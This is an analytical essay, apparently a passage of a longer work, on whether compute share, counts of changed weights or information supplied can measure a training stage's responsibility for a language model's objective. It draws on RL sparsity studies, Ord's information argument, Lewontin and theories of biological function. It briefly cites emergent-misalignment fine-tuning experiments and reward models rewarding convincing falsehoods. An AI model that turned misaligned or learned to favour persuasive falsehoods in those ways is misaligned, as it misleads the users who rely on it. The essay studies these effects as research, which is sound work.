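GPU-hours and FLOP measure how much compute a training stage used. The weight-change criterion measures how much the stage changed the network's parameters, and the information criterion measures how much the network could have learned from the stage's training signal. By these last two measures, reinforcement learning usually looks small, even when it used a lot of compute.

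### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published copies of ten models from before and after reinforcement learning. Their comparison covered seven algorithms, including GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and DPO, which they count as reinforcement learning although it generates no rollouts. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, with 86% unchanged in R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

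The changes were not confined to a few layers. Nearly every weight matrix changed, each in a similar proportion of its entries.

The researchers then tested whether the other weights mattered. They repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with an algorithm called PRIME, and froze every weight that hadn't changed the first time. The partly frozen models did slightly better than the fully trained ones. The partly frozen DPO model averaged 41.9 on five tests, against 40.3 for the fully trained one, and the partly frozen PRIME model solved 72.2% of a set of maths problems, against 69.8%. Most of the weights in the partly frozen models also matched those in the fully trained ones, 94.0% for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

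The scores are good evidence that the frozen weights did not need to change. The share of matching weights is less impressive than it looks, because the frozen ones match automatically. If 77% of weights stayed the same in the PRIME run, as in the published PRIME model, then about three in five of the weights that training could change also matched (13.5 of the remaining 23 percentage points).

The number of weights a stage changes seems to depend mainly on how closely the training text resembles what the model already writes, not on whether the stage trains on reward or next-token loss. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 91.2% of the weights stayed the same after supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written itself, but only about 7% did after DPO on text unlike the model's own. So we can't use the count to tell which objective a stage used.

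### Updates too small to see

The main objection to these counts is that they miss small changes, because the models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant decimal digits. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) raises this objection.

BF16 values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so a stored weight of that size changes only once its exact value has moved by more than half that distance. According to *AuroraRL* (2026), most weights in Qwen3-8B are between 0.001 and 0.1 in magnitude, while most single updates are between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. If training adds 0.000001 to a weight of 0.01, rounding removes the change, and it would take 31 such updates in the same direction to alter the stored number.

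Whether those 31 updates add up depends on the software. Developers commonly keep a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, FP32, which is precise enough to accumulate the updates. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that training with only a BF16 copy loses these updates permanently.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured how much the format matters. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters using GRPO and counted the weights that changed in an average step:

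| Number format | Weights that changed in one step |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 2.43% |
| BF16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

Reinforcement learning therefore moved nearly every weight at every step, but rounding hid almost all of the movement. These figures are for single steps, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after a whole run, over which small updates can add up.

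Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted any change in a weight's stored number over whole runs. They found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. This is a better test than the one used by Mukherjee and colleagues, who treated two values as equal if they differed by up to 0.00001, which can hide real changes in small weights. In Mukherjee and colleagues' own appendix, a stricter threshold lowered the unchanged share from 81% to 52% for one model and from 91% to 63% for another.

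Two models that started from Qwen3-14B-Base reached similar maths performance, but supervised fine-tuning changed 81.2% of the weights in one, while reinforcement learning changed 31.7% in the other. The difference between the methods is therefore real, but its size varies a lot. In a small model, more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning changed over 60% of the weights.

When Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate, so that more updates would be large enough to survive rounding, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They don't think precision is the whole explanation, because common training software already accumulates updates in FP32. They argue that reinforcement learning consistently concentrates its changes in certain regions of a pretrained network. In one layer, the weights changed by runs with the same starting model but different data and algorithms had an overlap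 of about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. When they rearranged the numbers in a layer without changing what the network computed, the overlap fell to chance. So the location of the changes depends partly on how the network stores a function, as well as on the function itself.

### Learning to reason with 13 numbers

Researchers can also limit how many numbers training may adjust and measure how much performance drops. LoRA, a common method for this, keeps each weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. At rank 1, the smallest setting, these are one column and one row. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training then adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

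Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that rank-1 LoRA did as well as full training when Llama 3.1 8B learned maths by reinforcement learning. LoRA trained 3 million parameters, equal to about 0.04% of the model's total.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds the following change to a weight matrix W:

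$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\,(v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \cdots + v_u P_u)\,V^{T}$$

U, Σ and V come from the pretrained matrix, and each P<sub>i</sub> is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v<sub>i</sub>, which many weight matrices can share. With 13 of these numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%.

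The size of this gain is unclear because Morris and colleagues give the starting score as 76% in their text but 88.2% in a table that takes its baselines from other work. The 13 numbers therefore added either 15 points or about 3. The result on harder problems is more convincing. This table gives the average score over six maths tests, including GSM8K, for models trained on a harder set of problems. Its first and last scores come from the same earlier work.

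| Numbers trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Training only thirteen parameters produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. That would fit the idea that reinforcement learning mostly draws on what pretraining supplied. However, all the tests were in maths, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. They note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They also started from a version of Qwen that had already been through post-training, so the result can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

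### Why the count says little about behaviour

Whether an update is small depends on what is counted. TinyLoRA trains only 13 numbers, but its formula uses them to change almost every entry of the matrices it applies to, so billions of weights change before rounding. Morris and colleagues call this update tiny, though Mukherjee and colleagues would call it dense.

Every weight in part of a network can also change without affecting behaviour. An attention head multiplies its input by one matrix and later multiplies the result by another. If we double every number in the first matrix and halve every number in the second, the head's output stays the same. A count of changed weights would still include all the weights in both matrices, and a measure of how far the weights moved would also show a change.

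Which weights change also matters. Zhu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on only the half of a model's weights that contributes most to the main structure of its matrices. The model moved away from its starting behaviour more slowly than when they trained only the other half.

A defender of the weight-change criterion could scale each change by its effect on the model's output. This would be a better measure, but it would measure behaviour, so the argument would no longer depend on the weights.

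### Ord's argument about information

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much a model could learn from each unit of compute. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so learning which one comes next could supply about 16 bits if the model knew nothing beforehand. A trained model can already guess much of what follows, and Ord estimates that each new token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

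In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives any score. If it succeeds with probability p, the score supplies on average:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail score supplies an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90% of the time and 0.08 bits at 99%. It supplies no information if the model always succeeds or always fails.

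If a rollout has 10,000 tokens and the model has an even chance of success, the score supplies 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens of text supplies about 30,000 bits by Ord's estimate. By the rule of thumb used earlier, pretraining takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and reinforcement learning takes 8, so pretraining supplies about 40,000 times as much information for the same compute. For an agent that writes a million tokens per task, the ratio would be about 4 million.

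### What a model learns from the information it gets

The 30,000 bits and the 1 bit are upper limits, and Ord warns that a model may learn much less than either. For example, if pretraining text records fair coin tosses, each toss supplies 1 bit because nobody can predict it. But once the model has learned that the coin is fair, further tosses teach it nothing useful. Some of the 3 bits per token must be like this, such as those that encode the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

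The size of the network also limits how much information it can keep from its training text. Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, was trained on about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, and can store about 30 bits per parameter. That works out at 3 bits per token, which matches his other estimate. Thinking Machines cites research in which networks stored only about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept 0.2 bits per token, or 2,000 bits from a 10,000-token text. This is a fifteenth of Ord's 30,000 bits, but still 2,000 times the maximum of one bit that a pass-or-fail score could supply.

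Models can also retain far less information than reinforcement learning supplies. In the GSM8K experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems three times, with four answers per problem each time. Those 90,000 answers could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the entire change to the model fits in the 13 trained numbers, which hold 208 bits.

The small amount of information from reinforcement learning may have been unusually relevant. Morris and colleagues point out that a worked solution doesn't indicate which of its details matter, so supervised fine-tuning pushes the model to reproduce all of them. In reinforcement learning, the features that lead to correct answers correlate with higher reward, and the effects of the others average out. Ord similarly says that information about whether a model succeeded at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while much of the text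 on the internet is of little use.

Developers can sometimes supply more than one bit per rollout by giving partial credit, as Cursor did when it scored style and communication as well as correct code. A coding agent also reads files and error messages during a rollout, and these could affect what it learns about software even when the final score is pass or fail.

The upper limit doesn't determine how quickly a model improves, either. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to Ord's separate estimate of how performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute. It cites an experiment in which one algorithm's scores rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's as compute increased. Both algorithms presumably received about the same amount of information per rollout.

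Ord guesses that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they train on but adds little breadth. This fits R1-Zero, whose maths scores rose dramatically while its ability to follow precise instructions got worse. Ord's guess is about abilities, and he doesn't use the argument to say what a model's objective is.

The measures also differ widely for R1-Zero. Its training used 5.3 million rollouts, so pass-or-fail scores could have supplied at most 5.3 million bits. For pretraining, the table uses Thinking Machines' estimate of about 1 bit per token, which is more favourable to reinforcement learning than Ord's estimate of 3.

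| Measure | Figure for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Share of GPU-hours | 3.5% |
| Share of FLOP (estimate) | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Weights changed | About 14% |
| Share of information supplied | At most about 0.00004% |

A reader of Kelsey Piper's column said that almost all the information in a language model is in the base model. The reader was therefore probably right, at least about models like R1-Zero. But R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose about fivefold during the stage that supplied less than a millionth of the information. A stage's share of the information is thus a poor guide even to how much it improves a model's performance, let alone to the model's objective.

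### The 99.9% calculation

The LessWrong contributor who replied about whether frontier models are now products of reinforcement learning used a simpler count. In pretraining, the contributor said, the model gets one score for each forward pass (one run of the network to produce the next token's probabilities), while in reinforcement learning it needs many passes to finish a rollout and get a score. The contributor guessed that common tasks usually take 1,000.

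If f is reinforcement learning's share of all forward passes, the two stages provide equal numbers of scored events when:

$$1 - f = \frac{f}{1000}, \qquad f = \frac{1000}{1001} \approx 99.9\%$$

By this count, reinforcement learning would have to make up 99.9% of training to shape the model as much as pretraining did. The contributor thought the true figure was probably lower, but still took the result as a sign that pretraining matters more than a simple comparison of compute suggests.

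One participant replied that the difference was even larger, because a single batch of pretraining text contains 10 to 100 million tokens and the model gets a loss for each one. Someone else objected that reinforcement learning also sends a gradient through every token of a rollout. That gradient contains less information in the strict sense, but the gap might be smaller if we count only information that a learner with limited computing power can use. Another objection was that post-training must have had a large effect, because current models have noticeably different personalities and code better than we would expect from imitation of their training text.

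The last objection is the strongest, because it compares the calculation with how models behave.

The required share also rises with rollout length, to 99.99% at 10,000 tokens and 99.9995% at 200,000 tokens. If a developer switches from maths answers of 1,000 tokens to coding sessions of 200,000 tokens and uses the same compute, the number of scored events falls by a factor of 200, so the count implies that reinforcement learning shapes the model far less. This is odd, because long coding sessions seem more likely than short maths answers to turn a text predictor into an agent.

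### What one bit can decide

Suppose a chess program contains the rules and can work out where each move is likely to lead. One extra bit determines whether it plays to win or to lose. Flipping that bit might change a single sign in the program and leave the rest of it the same. The change to the program and the information supplied are both negligible, but the program now pursues the opposite goal.

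The formal version of the information argument allows for this. Thinking Machines writes G for the update from one rollout, R for the unknown reward function and Adv for the rollout's advantage, and derives this limit:

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \leq H(\text{Adv})$$

The left side is how much the update reveals about the reward function, given the training so far. The model wrote the rollout without seeing its score, so only the advantage can carry new information about what the developers are rewarding. If the advantage can take B different values, the update can reveal at most log<sub>2</sub> B bits. These few bits help identify which of the possible reward functions applies. Ten bits are enough to pick one out of 1,024, however much the network knows about other things.

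Pretraining's large share of the information doesn't show which goal a language model ended up with. A defender of the information criterion can reply that one bit chooses between two goals only if the model can already pursue both, and pretraining probably supplied most of what that requires, much as it seems to have supplied the malicious characters behind emergent misalignment. But pretraining would have supplied the same options whichever goal the bit selected.

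The bits from reinforcement learning might sometimes specify only habits that tend to earn reward, rather than a goal. If Morris and colleagues are right that their 13 numbers mainly changed the model's style, the model could have become much better at maths without any change in its objective.

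## Whether compute share can measure causal responsibility

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.5% of the GPU-hours and at most about 0.5% of the FLOP, and it supplied less than a millionth of the information. It may not be possible to express a stage's influence on the model as a share, though. Shares make sense when each stage adds a separate part to the result, but a later stage of training changes the model that the earlier one produced.

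### A network with two weights

Suppose a network has only two weights, w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, which both start at 0. Stage one pulls both towards 1 for 990 steps, and each step closes 1% of the remaining distance, so they end at 0.99995. Stage two then minimises the square of w<sub>1</sub> for 10 steps, each of which halves w<sub>1</sub>. Its loss doesn't include w<sub>2</sub>, so that weight stays where it is:

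$$(0,\,0) \;\xrightarrow{\text{990 steps}}\; (1,\,1) \;\xrightarrow{\text{10 steps}}\; \left(\tfrac{1}{2^{10}},\,1\right) \approx (0.001,\,1)$$

Stage one had 99% of the steps, yet w<sub>1</sub> ended almost exactly at stage two's optimum. The other weight kept its value from stage one only because stage two had no effect on it. If we reverse the order, stage two does nothing because w<sub>1</sub> is already 0, and stage one then brings both weights to 1.

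| Training | Stage one's share of steps | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| 990 steps of stage one, then 10 of stage two | 99% | (0.001, 1) |
| 10 steps of stage two, then 990 of stage one | 99% | (1, 1) |
| 490 steps of stage one, then 10 of stage two | 98% | (0.001, 0.99) |
| 990 steps of stage one, then 1 of stage two | 99.9% | (0.5, 1) |

The first two rows have different results despite having the same compute shares. The third row has different shares from the first but nearly the same result, because most of stage one's later steps changed very little.

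Now add a penalty to stage two for moving w<sub>1</sub> away from 1, so that it minimises:

$$w_1^2 + \beta\,(w_1 - 1)^2, \qquad \text{with its optimum at} \quad w_1 = \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}$$

The optimum is 0.09 if β is 0.1, 0.5 if β is 1, and 0.9 if β is 9. The number of steps affects how close training gets to the optimum but doesn't change the optimum itself. The coefficient of the KL penalty in InstructGPT's training similarly helps determine how close the optimal model is to the reference model.

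Real networks are much more complicated than this example. A language model's weights act jointly, so a stage can rarely change one behaviour without affecting others. The example's two stages pull w<sub>1</sub> in opposite directions, but Cursor's experiment suggests that lower next-token loss can go with higher reward later. The example also fixes stage two's loss in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it learns from, so pretraining affects the text the later stage learns from. Ten steps are enough in the example only because the problem is so simple.

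The two numbers in the example also don't compute anything that could count as a learned objective, so the example refutes only the general rule that training ends up wherever the longest stage was heading. But a defender of premise 4 needs that rule, or some reason why it should hold for objectives when it doesn't hold for weights.

### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin found the same difficulty in claims that genes account for a certain share of a human trait. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), he uses the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. He argues that when causes interact, we cannot divide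 a single result between them, even in principle.

We can measure the compute used in pretraining and reinforcement learning in FLOP, just as we can measure bricks and mortar in litres. This common unit lets us add the two stages' compute together, but it doesn't make the stages separate contributions to the model.

The gain from reinforcement learning can depend on pretraining, as R1-Zero shows. Its accuracy on the AIME maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. Nobody reported running the same reinforcement learning on an untrained network, but its accuracy would almost certainly be zero. Such a network writes random tokens, so every answer would earn the same reward and the algorithm would have nothing to learn from.

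| | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0% (assumed) | 0% (assumed) |
| Pretraining | 15.6% | 77.9% |

The model loses 62.3 points without reinforcement learning and all 77.9 without pretraining. These losses add up to 140 points, far more than the model's full score. If we credit the stages in the order in which they happened, pretraining gets 20% of the final score and reinforcement learning gets 80%. In the opposite order, pretraining gets everything. Averaging the two orders, a standard method in game theory, gives pretraining 60% and reinforcement learning 40%. These shares add up to the full score, but the method assumes an equal split of the points that require both stages. It also gives reinforcement learning more than ten times its share of the GPU-hours.

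Lewontin says that the proper object of study is the norm of reaction, the whole table showing which trait results from each combination of genes and environment. Contributions can be separated in the special case where the effects add, so that the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. For training, this would mean that reinforcement learning added the same number of points to every base model. DeepSeek instead found that the method that added 62 points to its largest model's score on a competition did not meaningfully improve the scores of two much smaller models on the same competition.

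### Shares of the differences between models

Geneticists often measure how much of the variation in a trait across a population is associated with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objects that these measurements describe the population rather than the causes of the trait. If everyone in the population has the same genes, for example, none of the variation is genetic, however much the trait depends on genes.

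Two of the experiments on small fine-tuning datasets and pretraining text measured misaligned behaviour while varying only one stage of training. Tice and colleagues gave four models different pretraining text and identical post-training, so apart from chance, the differences between the finished models came entirely from pretraining. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on different code, so the differences between those copies came entirely from fine-tuning. Neither experiment implies that one stage is generally responsible for misaligned behaviour, because the researchers chose which stage to vary.

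A trait can be easy to change even when one cause explains most of the variation in it. Lewontin points out that genes could account for all the variation in a trait, yet a simple change in environment could still alter it completely. Otherwise inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable. Similarly, if pretraining explained every difference in how today's assistants answer some question, a few hundred fine-tuning examples might still change all their answers.

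### Why forces are easier to divide

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, begins *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988) by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics. Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law gives the electrical one, so we can answer it knowing only the details of the particle's own situation. If gravity alone would accelerate the particle at 10 metres per second squared and electricity alone at 5 in the same direction, the total is 15, and gravity contributes two-thirds of it.

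An effect with several causes can sometimes be divided among them. When gravity and electricity both act on a particle, we can work out how much each contributes because each has a law that gives its effect without reference to the other, and the two effects add.

Training only appears to pass this test. The final weights are exactly the starting weights plus the changes from the two stages, but in the two-weight example, stage one moved w<sub>1</sub> by 1 and stage two moved it by −0.999, so their contributions are about 1,000 and −999 times the final value of 0.001. Stage two's change also depends on stage one. Its first step moves w<sub>1</sub> by −0.5 if stage one has already run and by nothing if it hasn't, so there is no equivalent of Coulomb's law that gives stage two's effect by itself.

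Even if the weight changes were independent, their effects on behaviour might depend on each other. A model may need one circuit (a part of the network that does a particular job) to recognise an error message and another to choose a repair. A training stage that built only the second circuit would seem useless until another stage built the first.

### Comparing specified changes

A defender of compute shares can stop trying to divide the whole model among the training stages and instead ask what a particular change to one stage would do. This is the best reply to Lewontin, because his own account allows it. On that account, someone who knows the norm of reaction can say how a given change in environment would affect the phenotype of a given genotype.

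Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, turn the idea into a definition. Let θ be the finished model's parameters, θ<sub>−S</sub> the parameters it would have had if training had skipped the updates in stage S, and γ a measure of performance on an input x, such as the log-probability of the right answer. The effect of the stage is then:

$$\tau_S = \gamma(x, \theta) - \gamma(x, \theta_{-S})$$

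In one experiment, they removed every handwritten 4 from a set of training images and inserted a single 4 at one step. They estimated that this step greatly improved the network's ability to recognise 4s, although it used a tiny part of the compute. In another, they divided the fine-tuning of a language model that detects toxic comments into ten stages. The model had learned to associate toxicity with words about race, gender and religion. Eight stages strengthened this association and two weakened it. A stage's effect can therefore be negative, which a share of compute never is.

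Retraining a model without each stage would be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the effects from a record of the original run. They treat the effect of a stage as the sum of the effects of its steps, which is the additive assumption that Lewontin criticises. He grants that a complicated system may look additive close to its present state, but says this doesn't show how it will respond to large changes. When Zhang and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98 for the toxic-comment stages but only 0.55 for the first stage of a model trained on photographs of faces. Their limit on the error also grows exponentially with the number of steps that remain, so the method is least dependable for early stages such as pretraining. It is still unknown whether the method can work on very large models.

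Knowing exactly what would happen without any pretraining would be unhelpful, because developers would be post-training a network of random numbers and almost every ability would disappear. Smaller changes are more informative for a developer deciding how to divide compute between stages. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) describes controlled experiments with a fixed total budget. Spending part of it on a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning gave results 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on hard problems unlike those in training.

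In the same experiments, a model could apply its reasoning in unusual contexts only if pretraining had included at least a little text from those contexts. The effect of more reinforcement learning thus depends on the training that came before it. A comparison of stages under one training recipe may therefore fail for another, so it can't give a general rule for how much compute in one stage equals a given amount in another.

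The reply shows that compute can be useful, but it does not save premise 4. We can use compute to estimate how much a score would change if a developer moved 1% of the budget from one stage to another. To learn anything about the model's objective this way, we would need to measure that objective before and after the change, and if we could do that, we could simply measure it in the finished model.

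### Functions and recent selection

Biologists face a related problem when they say what a trait is for. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, distinguish features that natural selection built for their present role from features that are useful now, however they arose. They complain that biologists often confuse the two and had no good name for a feature that arose for another reason, or for none, and later became useful. They call such a feature an exaptation.

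Peter Godfrey-Smith's "A Modern History Theory of Functions" (1994) defines a trait's function as the effect that explains why natural selection has recently maintained it. Schwartz's "Proper Function and Recent Selection" (1999) repeats several of Godfrey-Smith's examples. Bones may first have stored phosphates, and the organs that some eels use to stun their prey may at first have only sensed it. Schwartz adds that feathers may have kept animals warm before any of them flew. It would be strange to conclude that a swallow's wing feathers are for insulation because that was their function for longer.

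For language models, the theory suggests looking at the latest training that maintained a circuit rather than the training that used the most compute. This is a better reason to use the most-recent-selection criterion than the mere fact that one stage came last. The later stage explains why the circuit still exists in its present form, though what an earlier stage built helps explain how it arose.

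The comparison depends on whether training is enough like natural selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that it is, because training tends to keep arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error, much as evolution keeps traits that increase fitness. But evolution acts on a population whose members vary, while training usually adjusts a single network. Reinforcement learning is somewhat closer to evolution, since the model produces different rollouts and the update favours some over others.

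Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, avoids this difficulty by using the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, in which a system can get its task from learning by feedback as well as from natural selection. On this view, the task depends on what reinforced the system's behaviour in the past. A frog snaps at small black flying things because they have usually been food, so its task is to catch food.

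Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict what people write and fails if its task is to name the capital. He argues that pretraining reinforces probable continuations even when they are false. RLHF can give a model a different task, because people choose between answers partly by what the answers mean.

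This seems right about what the two stages reward, although RLHF's task is harder to state than it first appears. If the reward model gives a high score to a convincing falsehood, the update won't penalize the error any more than pretraining would.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* suggests an objection to giving the later stage so much importance. Its author says fine-tuning is not why current models are impressive, since large pretrained models could already work as chatbots without it. This is a fair point about where the abilities came from. But on one of the theories Schwartz describes, feathers also did most of their evolving before flight, and that doesn't settle their current function. The paper's author also doubts that pretraining alone could give a model functions tied to the world, since a network could learn to predict a sophisticated artificial language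 whose words referred to nothing.

### Circuits that reinforcement learning kept, changed or never used

Suppose a coding agent inherits the circuit that counts characters in a line, and reinforcement learning gives less reward to rollouts with badly broken lines. This training will tend to maintain the circuit. Its function is now to keep lines to the right width, although it developed because it lowered next-token loss.

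A circuit's survival doesn't prove that this happened. Schwartz argues that a useful trait can persist because selection has had no recent variation to act on, or because selection favours something else the trait does. Researchers who thought a mouse gene called Syk was important for immune cells bred mice without it. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene also helps form blood vessels. Selection may therefore preserve Syk for its role in blood vessels, whatever it does for immunity. A network's character-counting circuit could likewise survive because its weights also help with something else that earns reward.

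Researchers could test this by damaging the circuit partway through reinforcement learning. If further training repaired it, and the repair stopped when they removed line width from the reward, that would be good evidence that the reward was maintaining the circuit for that purpose.

Some abilities learned in pretraining change during later training. Li and colleagues trained simple readouts on the internal activity of Llama 2 7B to predict tokens beyond the next one. The readouts were more accurate for the RLHF version on text it had generated than for the base model on its own text. The RLHF model may be putting what it learned about later tokens in pretraining to a new use, planning its replies. But the readouts can't rule out that its replies are just more predictable.

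Other circuits may play no part in reinforcement learning. A coding agent probably never has to write a sonnet in Icelandic during that stage, so nothing in it would select for the ability. Godfrey-Smith accepts that if traits survive through inertia, many claims about their functions will be false on his theory. Inertia should be common in networks, because a weight that receives no update doesn't change.

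Updates for other tasks can still damage an unused ability. Griffiths defends a similar theory in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, focusing particularly on vestigial traits, such as the eyes of animals that have lived in caves for many generations. InstructGPT's translation began to deteriorate in much the same way during reinforcement learning, until OpenAI added ordinary pretraining text to that stage. On the modern history theory, some of InstructGPT's circuits still had next-token prediction as a function at the end of training because of that added text. This is true whatever share of the compute GPT-3's pretraining used.

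Schwartz proposes a different rule, under which a trait's effect is one of its functions if selection favoured that effect at some time, perhaps long ago, and the effect has recently been useful. Under this rule, the character-counting circuit could keep the function of tracking line length even if reinforcement learning never varied it. The Icelandic sonnets would still have no current function if we count only usefulness during training, but they might have one if we also count usefulness to a user who asks for one.

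### One objective or several

Under the modern history theory, a language model has many functions rather than one objective, because the theory applies to traits and different circuits can survive because of different parts of the same reward. Cursor, for example, rewarded correct code, brevity and clear communication, and changed the reward during training. "The function of the model" has no clear meaning in the emergent misalignment experiments, where a later round of training on harmless examples determined the answers to ordinary questions, but prompts with code-related cues still brought out the effects of the earlier round.

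A function is also different from a goal. We can use the theory to identify which effects explain why training kept a circuit, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues call a purpose, but not to determine whether the network searches for ways to achieve anything.

Distillation makes even the functions hard to assign. By Williams's reasoning about pretraining, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model was trained to continue text, while its teacher was trained to get the answer right, although the two models may solve a problem in the same way. Tracing the student's function to the check on its training text would raise the textbook problem again, because textbook answers have also been checked.

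The "recent" period also needs a minimum length, or a single final update on limericks would give a coding agent the objective of writing limericks. Griffiths sets the minimum at the time a trait would take to decay if it were useless. For a network, that would mean enough training for unneeded circuits to deteriorate noticeably. On this account, a stage has to be long enough, whatever its share of the total compute. If 1,000 updates are enough to erode a circuit that no longer contributes to reward, they are enough whether the pretraining before them took ten times as much compute or a thousand times as much.
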